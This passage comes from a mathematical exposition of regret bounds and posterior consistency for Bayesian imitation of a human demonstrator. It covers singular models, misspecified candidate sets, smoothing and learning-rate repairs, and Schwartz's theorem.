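The exact volume of the ellipsoid gives the constant. The volume is V_d (2ε)^(d/2) / √(det J), where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius one in d dimensions. Multiplying by the prior density w(θ*), setting ε = d/(2T) and using Stirling's approximation for V_d turns the bound into

(d/2) ln(T/2π) + ½ ln det J + ln [1/w(θ*)] + ½ ln(πd)

In 1990, Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron proved that the first three terms are enough for independent observations, apart from an error that vanishes as T grows. The last term comes from the neighborhood's hard edge and is about half a nat for one parameter and 7.5 nats for a million parameters, when the first term is millions of nats. The exponential form has no such edge, so its integral is Gaussian and gives Clarke and Barron's three terms exactly.

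The true regret is lower by another d/2 nats. Clarke and Barron's exact value, which Haussler and Opper quote, has 2πe in place of 2π. This explains the half-nat gap between the exponential bound and the true regret in the rate-0.3 example. In any record of T actions, some θ close to θ* fits slightly better than θ*, by d/2 nats in total on average. That better fit lowers the mixture's regret, but the bound leaves out this reduction because it averages over histories before comparing candidates.

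The prior affects the bound through its density at the demonstrator. If the prior on a parameter is a bell curve and the demonstrator lies four standard deviations from its center, the density there is lower than at the center by a factor of e⁸, and the bound is 8 nats higher. This increase does not grow with the length of the run.

The Jeffreys prior, which Lattimore and Hutter discuss, has a density proportional to √(det J), so the second and third terms add up to the same number for every demonstrator. For a single rate, the bound after 100 actions is 2.5 nats. With a uniform prior, the bound is slightly smaller for a rate of 0.3, at 2.2 nats, but larger for rates close to 0 or 1.

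The quadratic approximation fails at the very edge. A demonstrator who always picks A has a divergence of −ln q from a candidate with rate q, which is close to 1 − q when q is near 1. Under the uniform prior, the mass of her neighborhood is therefore proportional to ε rather than √ε. Laplace's rule gives a run of T A's a probability of 1/(T + 1), so the imitator's regret is ln(T + 1), or 9.2 nats after 10,000 actions, compared with only 4.0 nats for the demonstrator with rate 0.3. The imitator learns the completely predictable demonstrator more slowly because the uniform prior puts so little mass near her. The Jeffreys prior puts more mass at the edges and reduces the regret to 5.2 nats.

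### Demonstrations that depend on one another

Clarke and Barron's theorem assumes that every observation is an independent draw from one distribution. Demonstrations rarely are, since a clerk's reply depends on the earlier emails in the thread and her habits change over the months. Lattimore and Hutter's logarithmic bound also covers sources that depend on the past and drift over time. In full, it is

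regret ≤ (d/2) ln(T/2π) + ½ ln det J_T + ln [1/w(θ*)] + a term that vanishes as T grows

Here J_T is the Fisher information averaged over the first T steps. The proof uses an ellipsoid around θ* whose radius is a constant divided by T, and weights the policies inside it by exp(−T × per-step divergence). This is the variational bound with a particular choice of Q.

The theorem requires the prior density to be continuous at θ*, and the bound is finite only if the density is also positive there. The per-step divergence must be twice differentiable at θ*, with zero slope. Its second derivatives must stay close to their values at θ* in a region that does not shrink as T grows, and the average Fisher information must not approach zero in any direction as T grows. A second theorem removes this last condition but has a slightly larger constant.

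Demonstrators who act partly out of habit satisfy these conditions. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between actions A and B and repeats her last action with probability 0.9. The imitator has a uniform prior over the chance that she repeats A and the chance that she repeats B, and half of the steps provide evidence about each. The formula gives a bound of 9.1 nats after 10,000 actions. If she has ten possible actions and the next one can depend in any way on the last, there are 90 parameters, and the leading term is 332 nats. Lattimore and Hutter note that this growth rate, half the number of parameters times ln T, is the best possible in the worst case.

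The linear regression example is closer to imitating a driver. The action is a number, such as a steering angle, and each candidate models it as a weighted sum of features of the situation plus random noise of known size. The bound holds for any fixed sequence of situations, however unpredictable, because the candidates model only the action taken in each situation.

Lattimore and Hutter also construct a case where regret grows faster. At step n, the candidate with parameter θ picks A with probability θ + aₙ(θ − ½)², capped at 1, where aₙ increases without limit. The demonstrator has θ = ½, so she picks A with probability ½ at every step, while every other candidate eventually picks A with certainty. If aₙ increases fast enough, the neighborhood narrows much faster than 1/√T, and regret exceeds ½ ln T by a growing amount. The neighborhood bound remains valid, but the neighborhood's prior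 mass falls with T as well as with ε. Candidates that resemble a person for a month and then drift away from her would have the same effect.

The reverse can also happen, for example when a parameter affects only the demonstrator's first 100 actions. The information per step about that parameter shrinks as T grows, which violates the last condition. The parameter then adds only a fixed number of nats to the exponential bound, equal to what 100 actions can reveal about it.

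All these formulas require T to be large compared with d. If there are ten possible actions and the next one can depend on the last three, the model has 9,000 parameters. With 10,000 demonstrations, the radius d/(2T) is then 0.45 nats per action, which is too large for the quadratic approximation to be reliable. For a model with more parameters than demonstrations, (d/2) ln T is of little use as a guarantee.

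### When many parameter settings give the same policy

Counting parameters can also greatly overstate the bound. Suppose the demonstrator sees a cue before each choice. Each candidate multiplies the cue by a weight u and then a weight v, and the result shifts its probability of picking A. This is about the smallest possible neural network, and its predictions depend on the weights only through the product uv. If the demonstrator ignores the cue, a candidate matches her whenever u or v is zero. The per-step divergence is roughly proportional to u²v², so the neighborhood is a cross-shaped region along both axes.

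Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses the same function as an example, on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1. If the divergence is exactly u²v² and the prior is uniform, the neighborhood's prior mass is √ε [1 + ½ ln(1/ε)], which is 0.056 at a radius of ε = 0.0001. If the divergence were u² + v², only one setting would match the demonstrator, and the neighborhood would be a disc with a prior mass of 0.00008, about 700 times smaller.

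Statisticians call a model singular when its Fisher information degenerates in this way. Levine gives the general scaling law. If the divergence is an analytic function of the parameters and the prior density is smooth and positive, then as ε goes to zero

W(B_ε) ≈ c ε^λ [ln(1/ε)]^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. In the smooth case, λ is d/2 and m is 1. For the two-weight network, λ is 1/2 and m is 2. Putting the law into the neighborhood bound gives a best radius of about λ/T and

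regret ≤ λ ln T − (m − 1) ln ln T + constant

With 10,000 demonstrations, the bound is about 3.7 nats for the two-weight network and 10.5 nats for the version with divergence u² + v².

Under these conditions, the learning coefficient is at most d/2, provided the demonstrator is not at the edge of the parameter space. The divergence grows at most quadratically around any matching setting, so every neighborhood contains a ball whose width is proportional to √ε. The ball's mass scales as ε^(d/2). The neighborhood has at least as much mass as the ball, and additional matching settings can only increase it.

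Sumio Watanabe proved that the upper bound λ ln T is also the true growth rate. His theorem requires independent observations, a parameter setting that matches the truth exactly, and a bound on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio in terms of its mean. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) states the version averaged over data sets, which is the one relevant to regret. The upper bound alone does not require independence. It follows from the neighborhood argument whenever the scaling law holds for the per-step divergence with constants that do not change with T.

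The same theorem gives an expected divergence of about λ/n on the next observation after n observations. The best radius in the proof is therefore roughly the imitator's expected error on its next prediction. For the rate-0.3 demonstrator after 10,000 actions, both are 0.00005 nats.

Singular models are common where candidates have hidden parts. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) lists mixtures of normal distributions, Boltzmann machines and hidden Markov models among those that researchers had analyzed. A hidden Markov model could describe a clerk who switches between two moods that the imitator cannot observe. If the actual clerk has only one mood, many parameter settings match her. The second mood's behavior can be anything if that mood never occurs, and the switching rates can be anything if the two moods act alike. The unused mood therefore adds less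 to the imitator's bound than a count of its parameters would suggest.

A single parameter can have the same effect if the policy responds to it only weakly. Suppose a policy picks A with probability 0.3 + s², and the demonstrator has s = 0. The divergence grows like s⁴, so the prior mass scales as ε^(1/4) and regret grows like ¼ ln T. Lattimore and Hutter show more generally, without assuming independence, that if all derivatives of the divergence below an even order k vanish, regret grows no faster than (d/k) ln T. In their extreme one-parameter example, the demonstrator always takes the same action, and a candidate departs from it with probability about e^(−1/θ). Every derivative of the divergence is zero at θ = 0. The neighborhood then has prior mass of about 1/ln(1/ε), and regret grows like ln ln T, which is about 2.6 after a million actions.

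The learning coefficient also matters for program-length priors. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) consider prediction by feeding random bits to a universal computer. They construct a single program that imitates a Bayesian with a continuous prior. The program picks a coarse region of parameter space at random, writes a symbol using the policy at the region's center, then subdivides the region and continues. At step t, the rounding error in the log probability is at most 1/t², so the total error is at most π²/6, or about 1.6 nats.

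The program's length is fixed, so it adds a constant to the universal predictor's excess loss, and the rest of the excess grows no faster than λ ln T. The proof requires computable candidates that give every symbol at least some minimum probability, and its final step assumes independent data. The bound improves on the exact-weight bound when no program can generate the digits of the demonstrator's parameters. Her exact policy then has no program and no weight, but the universal predictor's excess loss still grows at most logarithmically. Troiani and Murfet prove only an upper bound, and some other short program may predict the same demonstrator better.

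### When no fixed number of parameters is enough

A person's behavior may have no finite list of parameters. How hard a driver brakes depends on distance, speed, weather and much else, and each closer look at the relationship can reveal new detail. For such demonstrators, prior mass typically falls much faster than any power of ε. Suppose that −ln W(B_ε) grows like Cε^(−a) for some positive a. Minimizing Cε^(−a) + Tε gives

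ε = (aC/T)^(1/(1+a))

The best radius shrinks as T^(−1/(1+a)), more slowly than 1/T, and the bound grows as T^(a/(1+a)). Regret per action still goes to zero, but more slowly for larger a.

In one of Haussler and Opper's examples, a = 1 and each observation is an entire curve plus white noise, such as a noisy recording of a driver's brake pressure during one stop. Under the prior, the true curve is as jagged as the path of a randomly moving particle. With noise of unit strength, they prove that the average regret for large T lies between ⅜√T and ¾√T. That is 37.5 to 75 nats for 10,000 recorded stops and 375 to 750 nats for a million. Over the same increase, the regret for the rate-0.3 demonstrator rises from 4.0 to 6.3 nats.

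Haussler and Opper also prove that for large enough sets of demonstrators, regret must grow as a power of T, even with the best possible prior. They count how many policies are needed for every demonstrator to be within Hellinger distance δ of at least one of them. The square of this distance behaves like KL divergence at short range. If the logarithm of the count grows like δ^(−α), then worst-case regret grows roughly as T^(α/(α+2)) for independent observations. This is the same power as in the neighborhood bound, with a equal to α/2.

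Worst-case regret grows much faster when the demonstrator's choices depend on more features. A classical count by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov gives α = k when the demonstrator's probability of picking A can be any function of k features with a bounded slope. Worst-case regret then grows as T^(1/3) with one feature and as T^(5/6) with ten. Ignoring constant factors, the average regret per action after a million demonstrations is 0.0001 nats with one feature and 0.1 nats with ten. A prior for imitating people therefore has to favor some ways of responding to a situation over others, because treating all gently varying responses alike would require far too many demonstrations.

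| Prior mass of the neighborhood | Best radius | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| At least w at every radius | 0 | Constant, ln(1/w) |
| 1/ln(1/ε) | About 1/(T ln T) | ln ln T |
| ε^λ, with λ = d/2 in the smooth case | λ/T | λ ln T |
| exp(−Cε^(−a)) | Of order T^(−1/(1+a)) | T^(a/(1+a)) |

### How this compares with exact weight

The first row of the table is the textbook theorem, under which regret stays bounded. In every other row, regret grows without limit, but logarithmic growth is so slow that the difference can take a long time to matter. For a demonstrator at exactly 0.30, the prior with equal weight on 99 rates caps regret at 4.6 nats. Under the uniform prior, regret for the same demonstrator does not reach 4.6 nats until about 35,000 actions, and it is still below 14 after a trillion.

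No other predictor can avoid this growth for most demonstrators. *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) describes a result by the statistician Philip Dawid. For any Bayes mixture and any rival predictor, the rival's total advantage in log loss stays bounded on almost every history, for all demonstrators except a set of prior probability zero. For example, a predictor that starts with the rate 0.3 beats the uniform mixture by an unlimited amount when the demonstrator's rate is 0.3, but that rate has prior probability zero.

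An imitator can also combine the two kinds of prior. Hutter notes in a 2003 paper that the logarithmic bound extends to mixtures of discrete and continuous families. For example, half of the prior could be uniform and the other half divided equally among the rates 0, ½ and 1. A demonstrator at exactly ½ then has weight 1/6, which gives a bound of 1.8 nats for any number of demonstrations. For the demonstrator at 0.3, the bound is at most ln 2, or 0.7 nats, higher than under the purely uniform prior.

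Nobody knows how prior mass depends on the radius for a human demonstrator, but the invented example of a 12.5-million-bit exact policy and a million-bit approximation shows how the best radius could change with the number of demonstrations. If there is also a crude 100,000-bit program that comes within 0.05 nats per action, it gives the lowest bound below about 14 million demonstrated actions. The million-bit program gives the lowest bound from there to 1.6 billion actions, and the exact policy does after that. An imitator watching one action per second would take about 50 years to see 1.6 billion actions.

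## What if no policy the learner considers is close to the demonstrator?

The neighborhood bound is useful only if some candidates lie within a small radius of the demonstrator. None do if every candidate assigns zero probability to an action she occasionally takes, which makes their divergence from her infinite. Every candidate may also differ from her by a finite amount that no choice of parameters removes. A small change to the candidates can remove the infinite divergence with little loss, but a finite gap can add to the imitator's error at every step, however many demonstrations it sees.

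### Candidates that rule out a rare action

Suppose a clerk has ten possible actions for a certain kind of email. Out of every 1,000 such emails, she sends the standard reply to 999 and forwards one to her manager. A candidate that always sends the standard reply copies her almost perfectly, but its divergence is infinite because it assigns zero probability to forwarding.

Under some natural priors, practically every candidate has infinite divergence from the true distribution. Salomond (2013), in *Concentration rate and consistency of the posterior under monotonicity constraints*, considers quantities whose density never increases, as might be true of the time a clerk takes to answer an email. Each candidate is a weighted average of uniform distributions that start at zero and end at different points. A candidate built from finitely many of them gives density zero to any time beyond its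 last endpoint, so the divergence is infinite if the true distribution extends even slightly further. For most true distributions, the candidates at infinite divergence have a total prior probability of one, so every neighborhood of the true distribution has prior mass zero.

Yet Salomond proves that the posterior concentrates near the truth at nearly the best possible worst-case rate. The result uses Hellinger distance, which stays finite when a candidate gives zero probability to something that happens. The proof truncates the true distribution at a point late enough that all n observations will probably fall before it, and compares the distributions only up to that point. A regret bound can't use this truncation directly, because regret averages over all histories, including those with a very late answer.

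### Mixing in a little uniform choice

The usual cure is to make every candidate choose at random a small fraction γ of the time. With A possible actions, each candidate π becomes

π_γ(a | h) = (1 − γ) π(a | h) + γ/A

Every action now has a probability of at least γ/A, so no single action can add more than ln(A/γ) nats to the loss. Each action also keeps at least a fraction 1 − γ of its old probability, so the change adds at most −ln(1 − γ) nats to the loss per step, which is about γ.

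| γ | Probability of forwarding | Divergence per email | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.0082 | 16.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.0037 | 11.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0022 | 9.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0080 | 6.9 |

The table shows the result, in nats, for the candidate that always sends the standard reply. The best γ is about equal to the frequency of the action the candidate left out. At γ = 0.001, the candidate's errors add up to 22 nats over 10,000 emails. The best value doesn't have to be chosen in advance, because dividing the prior's weight equally among the four positive values in the table raises the bound by at most ln 4, or about 1.4 nats, in total.

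The random choice has to be mixed in at every step. In a technical part of his proof, Ryabko instead averages a whole predictor half and half with a policy that always chooses uniformly. This caps the total loss at T ln A + ln 2, but a single action can still rule out a good candidate. If the clerk's imitator has only the always-reply policy and the uniform policy, the first forwarded email permanently reduces the always-reply policy's posterior weight to zero. From then on, the imitator chooses uniformly among ten actions and loses about 2.3 nats per email.

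Imitators that fit a single policy by maximum likelihood have the same weakness. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block et al., 2025) shows that such an imitator can learn nothing useful even when a good candidate is available. One of the paper's remedies mixes each candidate with the demonstrator's action probabilities. This works when the demonstrator is a large model that a smaller one is learning to copy, but not when the demonstrator is a person, whose action probabilities are unknown. Another remedy replaces the logarithm with a bounded function, which limits the influence of a single action to which a candidate assigns zero probability, but it requires an impractical search over pairs of policies.

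*About the non-asymptotic behaviour of Bayes estimators* (Birgé, 2014) shows that if the demonstrator's probability for an action is never more than M times the candidate's, the KL divergence is at most (4 + 2 ln M) times the squared Hellinger distance. The floor on probabilities limits M. With ten actions and γ = 0.001, M is at most 10,000 and the factor is about 22. A smoothed candidate that is close to the demonstrator in Hellinger distance is therefore reasonably close in KL divergence too.

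For deterministic policies, the divergence is either zero or infinite, so *Learning When to Stop* (2026) instead measures the gap by the probability that a candidate and the demonstrator ever differ during an episode. Smoothing the candidate makes the divergence finite. If the candidate's action differs from the demonstrator's at a fraction δ of steps, its smoothed version has a per-step divergence of at most about δ ln(A/γ) + γ, where A is the number of actions and γ is the smoothing weight. With ten actions and δ and γ both at 0.01, this bound is about 0.08 nats.

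### Softmax policies and large logits

Most neural network policies never give an action probability zero. The network computes a score for each action, called a logit, and a function called softmax makes the action's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. But such a policy can't exactly match a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given situation, because that would require an infinite logit.

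If the favored action's logit exceeds each of the others by g, the divergence from such a demonstrator is ln(1 + (A − 1)e^(−g)). With ten actions, the divergence is 0.01 nats at g = 6.8, 0.0001 at g = 11.4 and 0.000001 at g = 16.0. It can be made arbitrarily small, but the closest candidates have large logits, and the prior may give those candidates very little mass.

Suppose the prior on the lead is a bell curve centered at zero. With a standard deviation of 5, the neighborhood bound after 10,000 actions is about 5.4 nats at the best radius, compared with about 55 nats for a standard deviation of 1. If the designer restricts logits to the range from −5 to 5, the lead can't exceed 10, and the divergence can't go below 0.0004 nats.

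A similar trade-off appears in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026), which bounds the error of a maximum-likelihood imitator with softmax policies. As the allowed logits grow, the error from being unable to match the expert exactly falls exponentially. But the largest log ratio between the expert's probabilities and a candidate's grows in proportion to the logits, and this ratio multiplies the statistical error.

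### A gap that more demonstrations cannot close

The approximation gap, ε₀, is the smallest per-step divergence that any candidate can reach, or approach. If it is positive, every neighborhood with a smaller radius is empty. The bound then has to use a radius of ε₀ plus some margin ε:

regret ≤ −ln W(B_(ε₀+ε)) + T(ε₀ + ε)

More demonstrations let the margin shrink, but the guaranteed average regret never falls below ε₀ per action.

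Suppose the demonstrator is again the one who repeats her last action with probability 0.9, but every candidate ignores the past and picks A at a fixed rate. The best candidate picks A half the time, and its divergence from her is 0.368 nats per action, or about 3,681 nats after 10,000 actions. When the candidates had one step of memory, the bound was 9.1.

Changing the prior over rates would barely reduce regret. A mixture assigns each history a weighted average of its candidates' probabilities, so it never assigns more than the candidate that fits best in hindsight. The best rate in hindsight improves on a rate of one half by only about 4.5 nats on average, so regret is at least about 3,676 nats under any prior over fixed rates.

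But a positive gap doesn't always make regret grow linearly. With the fair-coin demonstrator, when each candidate gave one letter a probability of 0.9, the gap was 0.51 nats per action, yet the mixture's regret was zero.

### Why a person is hard to match

A driver may brake for a pedestrian the camera doesn't show, and a clerk may remember a phone call the email record doesn't include. Rohatgi and colleagues list partial observability, dependence on the full history and limited model capacity among the reasons a policy class can fail to contain the demonstrator's policy.

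Even if the driver has hidden information, her behavior still corresponds to a policy in the set of all policies, because averaging over what she might be seeing gives a probability that she brakes after each recorded history. But this probability can depend on the past in a complicated way, because her earlier actions give clues about what she has seen. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) studies imitation of experts who observe factors that the learner can't. If the history contains all the information in those factors, the paper's error bound is the same as for an expert with no private information.

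People's behavior also changes over time. Suppose a demonstrator switches every 1,000 actions between picking A at rates of 0.1 and 0.5. The best fixed rate is 0.3, which leaves a gap of 0.10 nats per action, or about 1,018 nats over 10,000 actions. Ryabko describes a Bayesian method by Frans Willems that puts a prior on all possible sequences of change points and learns afresh after each change. If this prior gives each step a 0.001 probability of a change and draws each new rate uniformly, regret is at most about 102 nats. Roughly 72 of these come from locating the changes and 30 from learning the ten rates.

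If part of the demonstrator's behavior remains unexplained, Ryabko suggests using candidates that leave that part arbitrary, with fair coin flips as the prior for it. The imitator then keeps making errors on that part, but it can still learn the rest.

A gap caused by limited network size is harder to fix by adding candidate policies. A small network may be unable to represent a person's policy at any setting of its weights, and a larger one needs more computation. For language models, we can only find out how large this gap is by measuring it.

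### What the posterior does when every candidate is wrong

The neighborhood bound already covers this case for log loss. If the best candidate lies inside a smooth family with d parameters, nearby candidates lose mass with the radius just as before, and

regret ≤ Tε₀ + (d/2) ln T + constant

Grünwald and van Ommen point out in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) that Barron's proof of such a bound holds even if the candidates are completely wrong. The imitator predicts almost as well as the best candidate, or better.

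Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that for independent draws from one distribution, the posterior concentrates near the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The three main conditions are that this divergence is finite, the prior puts enough mass near that candidate, and the set of candidates is not too complex for the data to separate the worse ones from the best. In their regression example, a Bayesian who wrongly assumes normally distributed errors still recovers the right curve. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples showing that prior mass near the closest candidate isn't enough on its own.

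The closest candidate may also be wrong about the feature we care about. Syring and Martin (2022), in *Gibbs posterior concentration rates under sub-exponential type losses*, note that a feature of interest, such as a quantile, generally differs between the truth and the KL-closest candidate, and that more data don't remove this bias. A model of a driver could be the closest available on average and still be wrong about how often she brakes for cyclists.

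Grünwald and van Ommen use two coins to show how a misspecified posterior can become overconfident. The candidates pick A at rates of 0.2 and 0.8, the prior gives them equal weight, and the demonstrator's actual rate is 0.5. Both candidates diverge from the demonstrator by 0.223 nats per action, so they are equally bad. But each A multiplies the odds in favor of 0.8 by four, and each B divides them by four, so a small chance surplus of either action produces extreme odds. After 10,000 actions, the posterior has about an 80 percent chance of favoring one of the candidates by more than 2⁵⁰ to 1.

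The mixture's regret here is about 2,177 nats, compared with 2,231 for either candidate alone, because it gives more weight to whichever candidate has fit better so far. This difference of about 55 nats grows only like √T, so the mixture's regret still grows linearly.

### When the mixture beats its best member

The mixture can gain a fixed amount per step only if it keeps averaging candidates that disagree. Grünwald and van Ommen measure the disagreement with the mixability gap, which is the expected log loss of a candidate drawn from the posterior minus the log loss of the mixture. The gap is zero only when the candidates that still have posterior weight agree about the outcome. For independent observations, a candidate drawn from the posterior can't do better on average than the best candidate, so the sum of the mixability gaps limits how far ahead of the best candidate the mixture can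 get.

An imitator can calculate this gap from its own posterior without knowing the demonstrator's policy. For the fair-coin demonstrator with the 0.9 candidates, the gap is 0.51 nats at every step, which is the amount by which the mixture beats each candidate. If the demonstrator came from the prior, the gap should soon become small. Grünwald and van Ommen prove that its expected value then very probably shrinks at least as fast as (ln n)/n, for countable sets of candidates and under some further conditions. A gap that stays large is a warning that the list of candidates is wrong.

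Averaging can give good log loss but predictions that are bad in other respects. In one of their simulations, half the data points lie exactly at (0, 0), and the other half scatter around a flat line at height zero. The candidates are polynomials of degree up to 50, each with the same amount of noise everywhere. The flat line is the best candidate by both log loss and squared error, but the posterior gives more weight to wiggly curves. The average of these curves predicts very little noise at the origin, which lowers the log loss on the points there by more than the errors elsewhere raise it.

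In the main experiment, which uses many separate inputs instead of powers of one input, the mixture's log loss was at least 30 nats lower than the best candidate's after about 90 observations. But until about 100 observations, its squared error was roughly three times the best candidate's. A steering program that acts on the mixture's average angle could have the same problem if the driver holds the wheel perfectly straight half the time.

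Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* gives a case where Bayesian learning stays suboptimal however much data it gets. The task is to predict a yes-or-no label. One classifier errs on 20 percent of both easy and hard examples. Infinitely many others are always right on easy examples and guess on hard ones, which make up just under 72 percent of the total, so they err nearly 36 percent of the time. The learner's candidates are built on the false assumption that a classifier's error rate is the same on all examples.

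With so many guessers, one of them will have made no mistakes so far. After 1,000 examples, it takes about 2⁷²⁰ guessers to get one with a perfect record, and the prior declines slowly enough to give that guesser a weight of about 2⁻⁷²⁰. The good classifier's 200 or so errors reduce its likelihood by a factor of about 2⁷²², so the lucky guesser ends up with more posterior weight if the share of hard examples is slightly below 72 percent. Both exponents grow in proportion to the amount of data, and a new lucky guesser replaces each one that fails. The Bayesian classifier's error rate therefore stays near 36 percent, even though the prior gives positive weight to a classifier with a 20 percent error rate.

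This doesn't contradict the log-loss bound, because the Bayesian classifier always picks the more probable label instead of reporting probabilities. Sampling actions from the mixture doesn't expose an imitator to this problem in the way that taking the most probable action does.

### Lowering the learning rate

The best-known repair makes the posterior respond less strongly to data by raising each candidate's likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, called the learning rate. Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayes, while η = 0 keeps the posterior equal to the prior.

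Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm chooses η from the data. For each value, it goes through the observations in order and adds up the expected log loss of a candidate drawn from the current posterior. It then picks the η with the smallest total. Because this score uses single candidates instead of their average, a posterior can't do well by mixing bad candidates whose errors cancel. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose η of about 0.4 and predicted well. Across the experiments, it did much better than ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when it was right. Choosing η by Bayesian methods did not fix the problem.

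*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) explains why a small η can work by describing the modified posterior as the ordinary posterior of a different, correctly specified model. How small η must be depends on the unknown truth, so Syring and Martin suggest decreasing it slowly as data accumulate.

Khribch and Alquier (2026), in *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds*, prove error bounds for these posteriors when the model is wrong and the observations are independent but each has its own distribution. The bounds don't cover a clerk whose next reply depends on the last.

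A reduced learning rate makes the neighborhood bound weaker, but not by much. For η at most 1, the average of the candidates' probabilities is at least the average of their η-th powers, raised to the power 1/η. Multiplying these averages over the run makes the rescaling factors cancel as before, which leaves

regret ≤ −(1/η) ln W(B_ε) + Tε

At η = 0.4, the prior-mass term is 2.5 times as large. For the rate-0.3 demonstrator after 10,000 actions, the bound rises from 5.2 to about 12 nats at the same radius.

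A lower learning rate does not narrow the approximation gap, because it leaves the term Tε unchanged. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend ordinary Bayes when only log loss matters. The lower rate is for imitators that act on a single candidate, the average action or the most probable action.

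## Does the posterior settle on policies near the demonstrator?

A Bayes mixture can predict well even if none of its candidates would, as in the fair-coin example. Good predictions are enough for an imitator that samples each action from the mixture. Other imitators rely on individual candidates, and might draw one policy from the posterior and follow it for a whole episode, or use only the policy with the highest weight. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator relies on its top-ranked policies. Such imitators need the posterior to concentrate near the demonstrator, a property statisticians call posterior consistency.

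The usual measure of nearness between two action distributions p and q is the Hellinger distance h, where h² is the sum over actions of (√p − √q)². The distance h ranges from 0 to √2, and h² is about half the KL divergence when the distributions are close. A consistent posterior predicts well because h² is convex. If 99 percent of the posterior lies within a distance of 0.1 of the demonstrator, the mixture's squared distance from the demonstrator is at most about 0.03. A posterior can predict well without being consistent, so consistency requires more than the neighborhood bound does.

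### Schwartz's theorem

In 1949, Joseph Doob proved that the posterior is consistent for all demonstrators outside a set of prior probability zero. That set can be very large. In *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems* (1999), Barron, Schervish and Wasserman give the extreme case of a prior with all its weight on one policy. Doob's theorem applies, but the posterior is wrong whenever the demonstrator follows any other policy.

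Lorraine Schwartz's theorem of 1965 applies to a particular demonstrator. Kleijn (2022), in *The frequentist theory of Bayesian statistics*, states it for independent observations from one distribution. Let V be the set of policies outside some neighborhood of π*. The posterior mass of V goes to zero with probability one if

1. W(B_ε) > 0 for every ε > 0, and
2. there are tests φ_T, with values between 0 and 1, such that the average of φ_T under π* goes to zero and the largest average of 1 − φ_T under any π in V also goes to zero.

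A test maps the data to a number between 0 and 1, which is the probability of rejecting the hypothesis that the data came from the demonstrator. The second condition requires that false alarms become rare and that the test eventually detects every distant policy, at a rate that does not depend on the policy. The test can use π* because the test appears only in the proof.

To see what each condition does, let L(π) = P(h | π) / P(h | π*) be the likelihood of a policy relative to the demonstrator's. The posterior mass of V is

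W(V | h) = ∫ over V of L(π) dW(π) / ∫ L(π) dW(π)

The first condition keeps the denominator from becoming too small. By the law of large numbers, ln L(π) is about −T times the policy's divergence from the demonstrator, so L(π) shrinks slowly for policies in a small neighborhood of the demonstrator. Because every such neighborhood has positive prior mass, the denominator eventually exceeds e^(−αT) for any positive α.

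The numerator is harder to control. Averaged over the demonstrator's histories, L(π) can equal 1 for every policy, however distant, because the sum of P(h | π*) · P(h | π)/P(h | π*) over histories is the sum of P(h | π). For a distant policy, L(π) is tiny on most histories and enormous on a few. With infinitely many distant policies, L(π) may be large by chance for some of them at any given time.

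The tests remove those streaks. When a test rejects, the proof bounds the posterior mass of V by 1, which adds little to the overall bound because false alarms are rare. When it accepts, the average of L(π)(1 − φ_T) is the probability that the test would fail to detect π if π had produced the data. Kleijn shows that if suitable tests exist, so do tests whose errors shrink like e^(−βT). The numerator then shrinks faster than the denominator, since α can be smaller than β.

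Whether tests exist depends on the set of candidates and on the meaning of "near". Wu and Ghosal (2008), in *Kullback Leibler property of kernel mixture priors in Bayesian density estimation*, note that they always exist for the weak topology, which compares averages of bounded continuous functions. If the demonstrator chooses among finitely many actions with fixed probabilities, two policies are weakly close when their action probabilities are close, so positive prior mass is enough. If actions are continuous, two policies can be weakly close and still have very different densities.

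For Hellinger distance, Kleijn and Zhao (2017), in *Criteria for posterior consistency and convergence at a rate*, give a version of the theorem that requires finitely many balls of any given radius to cover all the candidates. If a ball of radius r/2 is centered on a policy at distance r from the demonstrator, every policy in the ball is at least r/2 from her, and results by Lucien Le Cam and Lucien Birgé provide a test for that ball with error probabilities of at most exp(−Tr²/8). Combining the tests for all N balls into one that rejects if any of them does gives a false-alarm rate of at most N exp(−Tr²/8). With r = 0.1 and a million balls, this bound falls below 1 percent after about 15,000 observations.

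Kleijn and Zhao also describe Stephen Walker's alternative, which allows infinitely many balls. It requires positive prior mass in every KL neighborhood and a finite sum of the square roots of the balls' prior masses. The sum is finite for masses proportional to 1/n³ but not for masses proportional to 1/n².

Consistency doesn't even require positive prior mass in every KL neighborhood of the demonstrator. Suppose a clerk answers every email within a one-hour window, and the imitator must learn when the window starts. Every candidate with a different start has infinite KL divergence from the clerk, but Kleijn and Zhao prove that the posterior can still be consistent in models of this kind.

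### How quickly the posterior narrows

In 2000, Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart, in *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions*, extended Schwartz's theorem to neighborhoods that shrink as data accumulate. They write ε for a distance, whose square corresponds to the radius ε of a KL neighborhood. To keep the two apart, let r_T be the distance, with r_T → 0 and T r_T² → ∞. For some constant c > 0 and some sets of policies S_T, the conditions are

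1. W{π : E[ln(π*/π)] ≤ r_T² and E[(ln(π*/π))²] ≤ r_T²} ≥ exp(−c T r_T²)
2. ln D(r_T, S_T) ≤ T r_T²
3. W(policies outside S_T) ≤ exp(−(c + 4) T r_T²)

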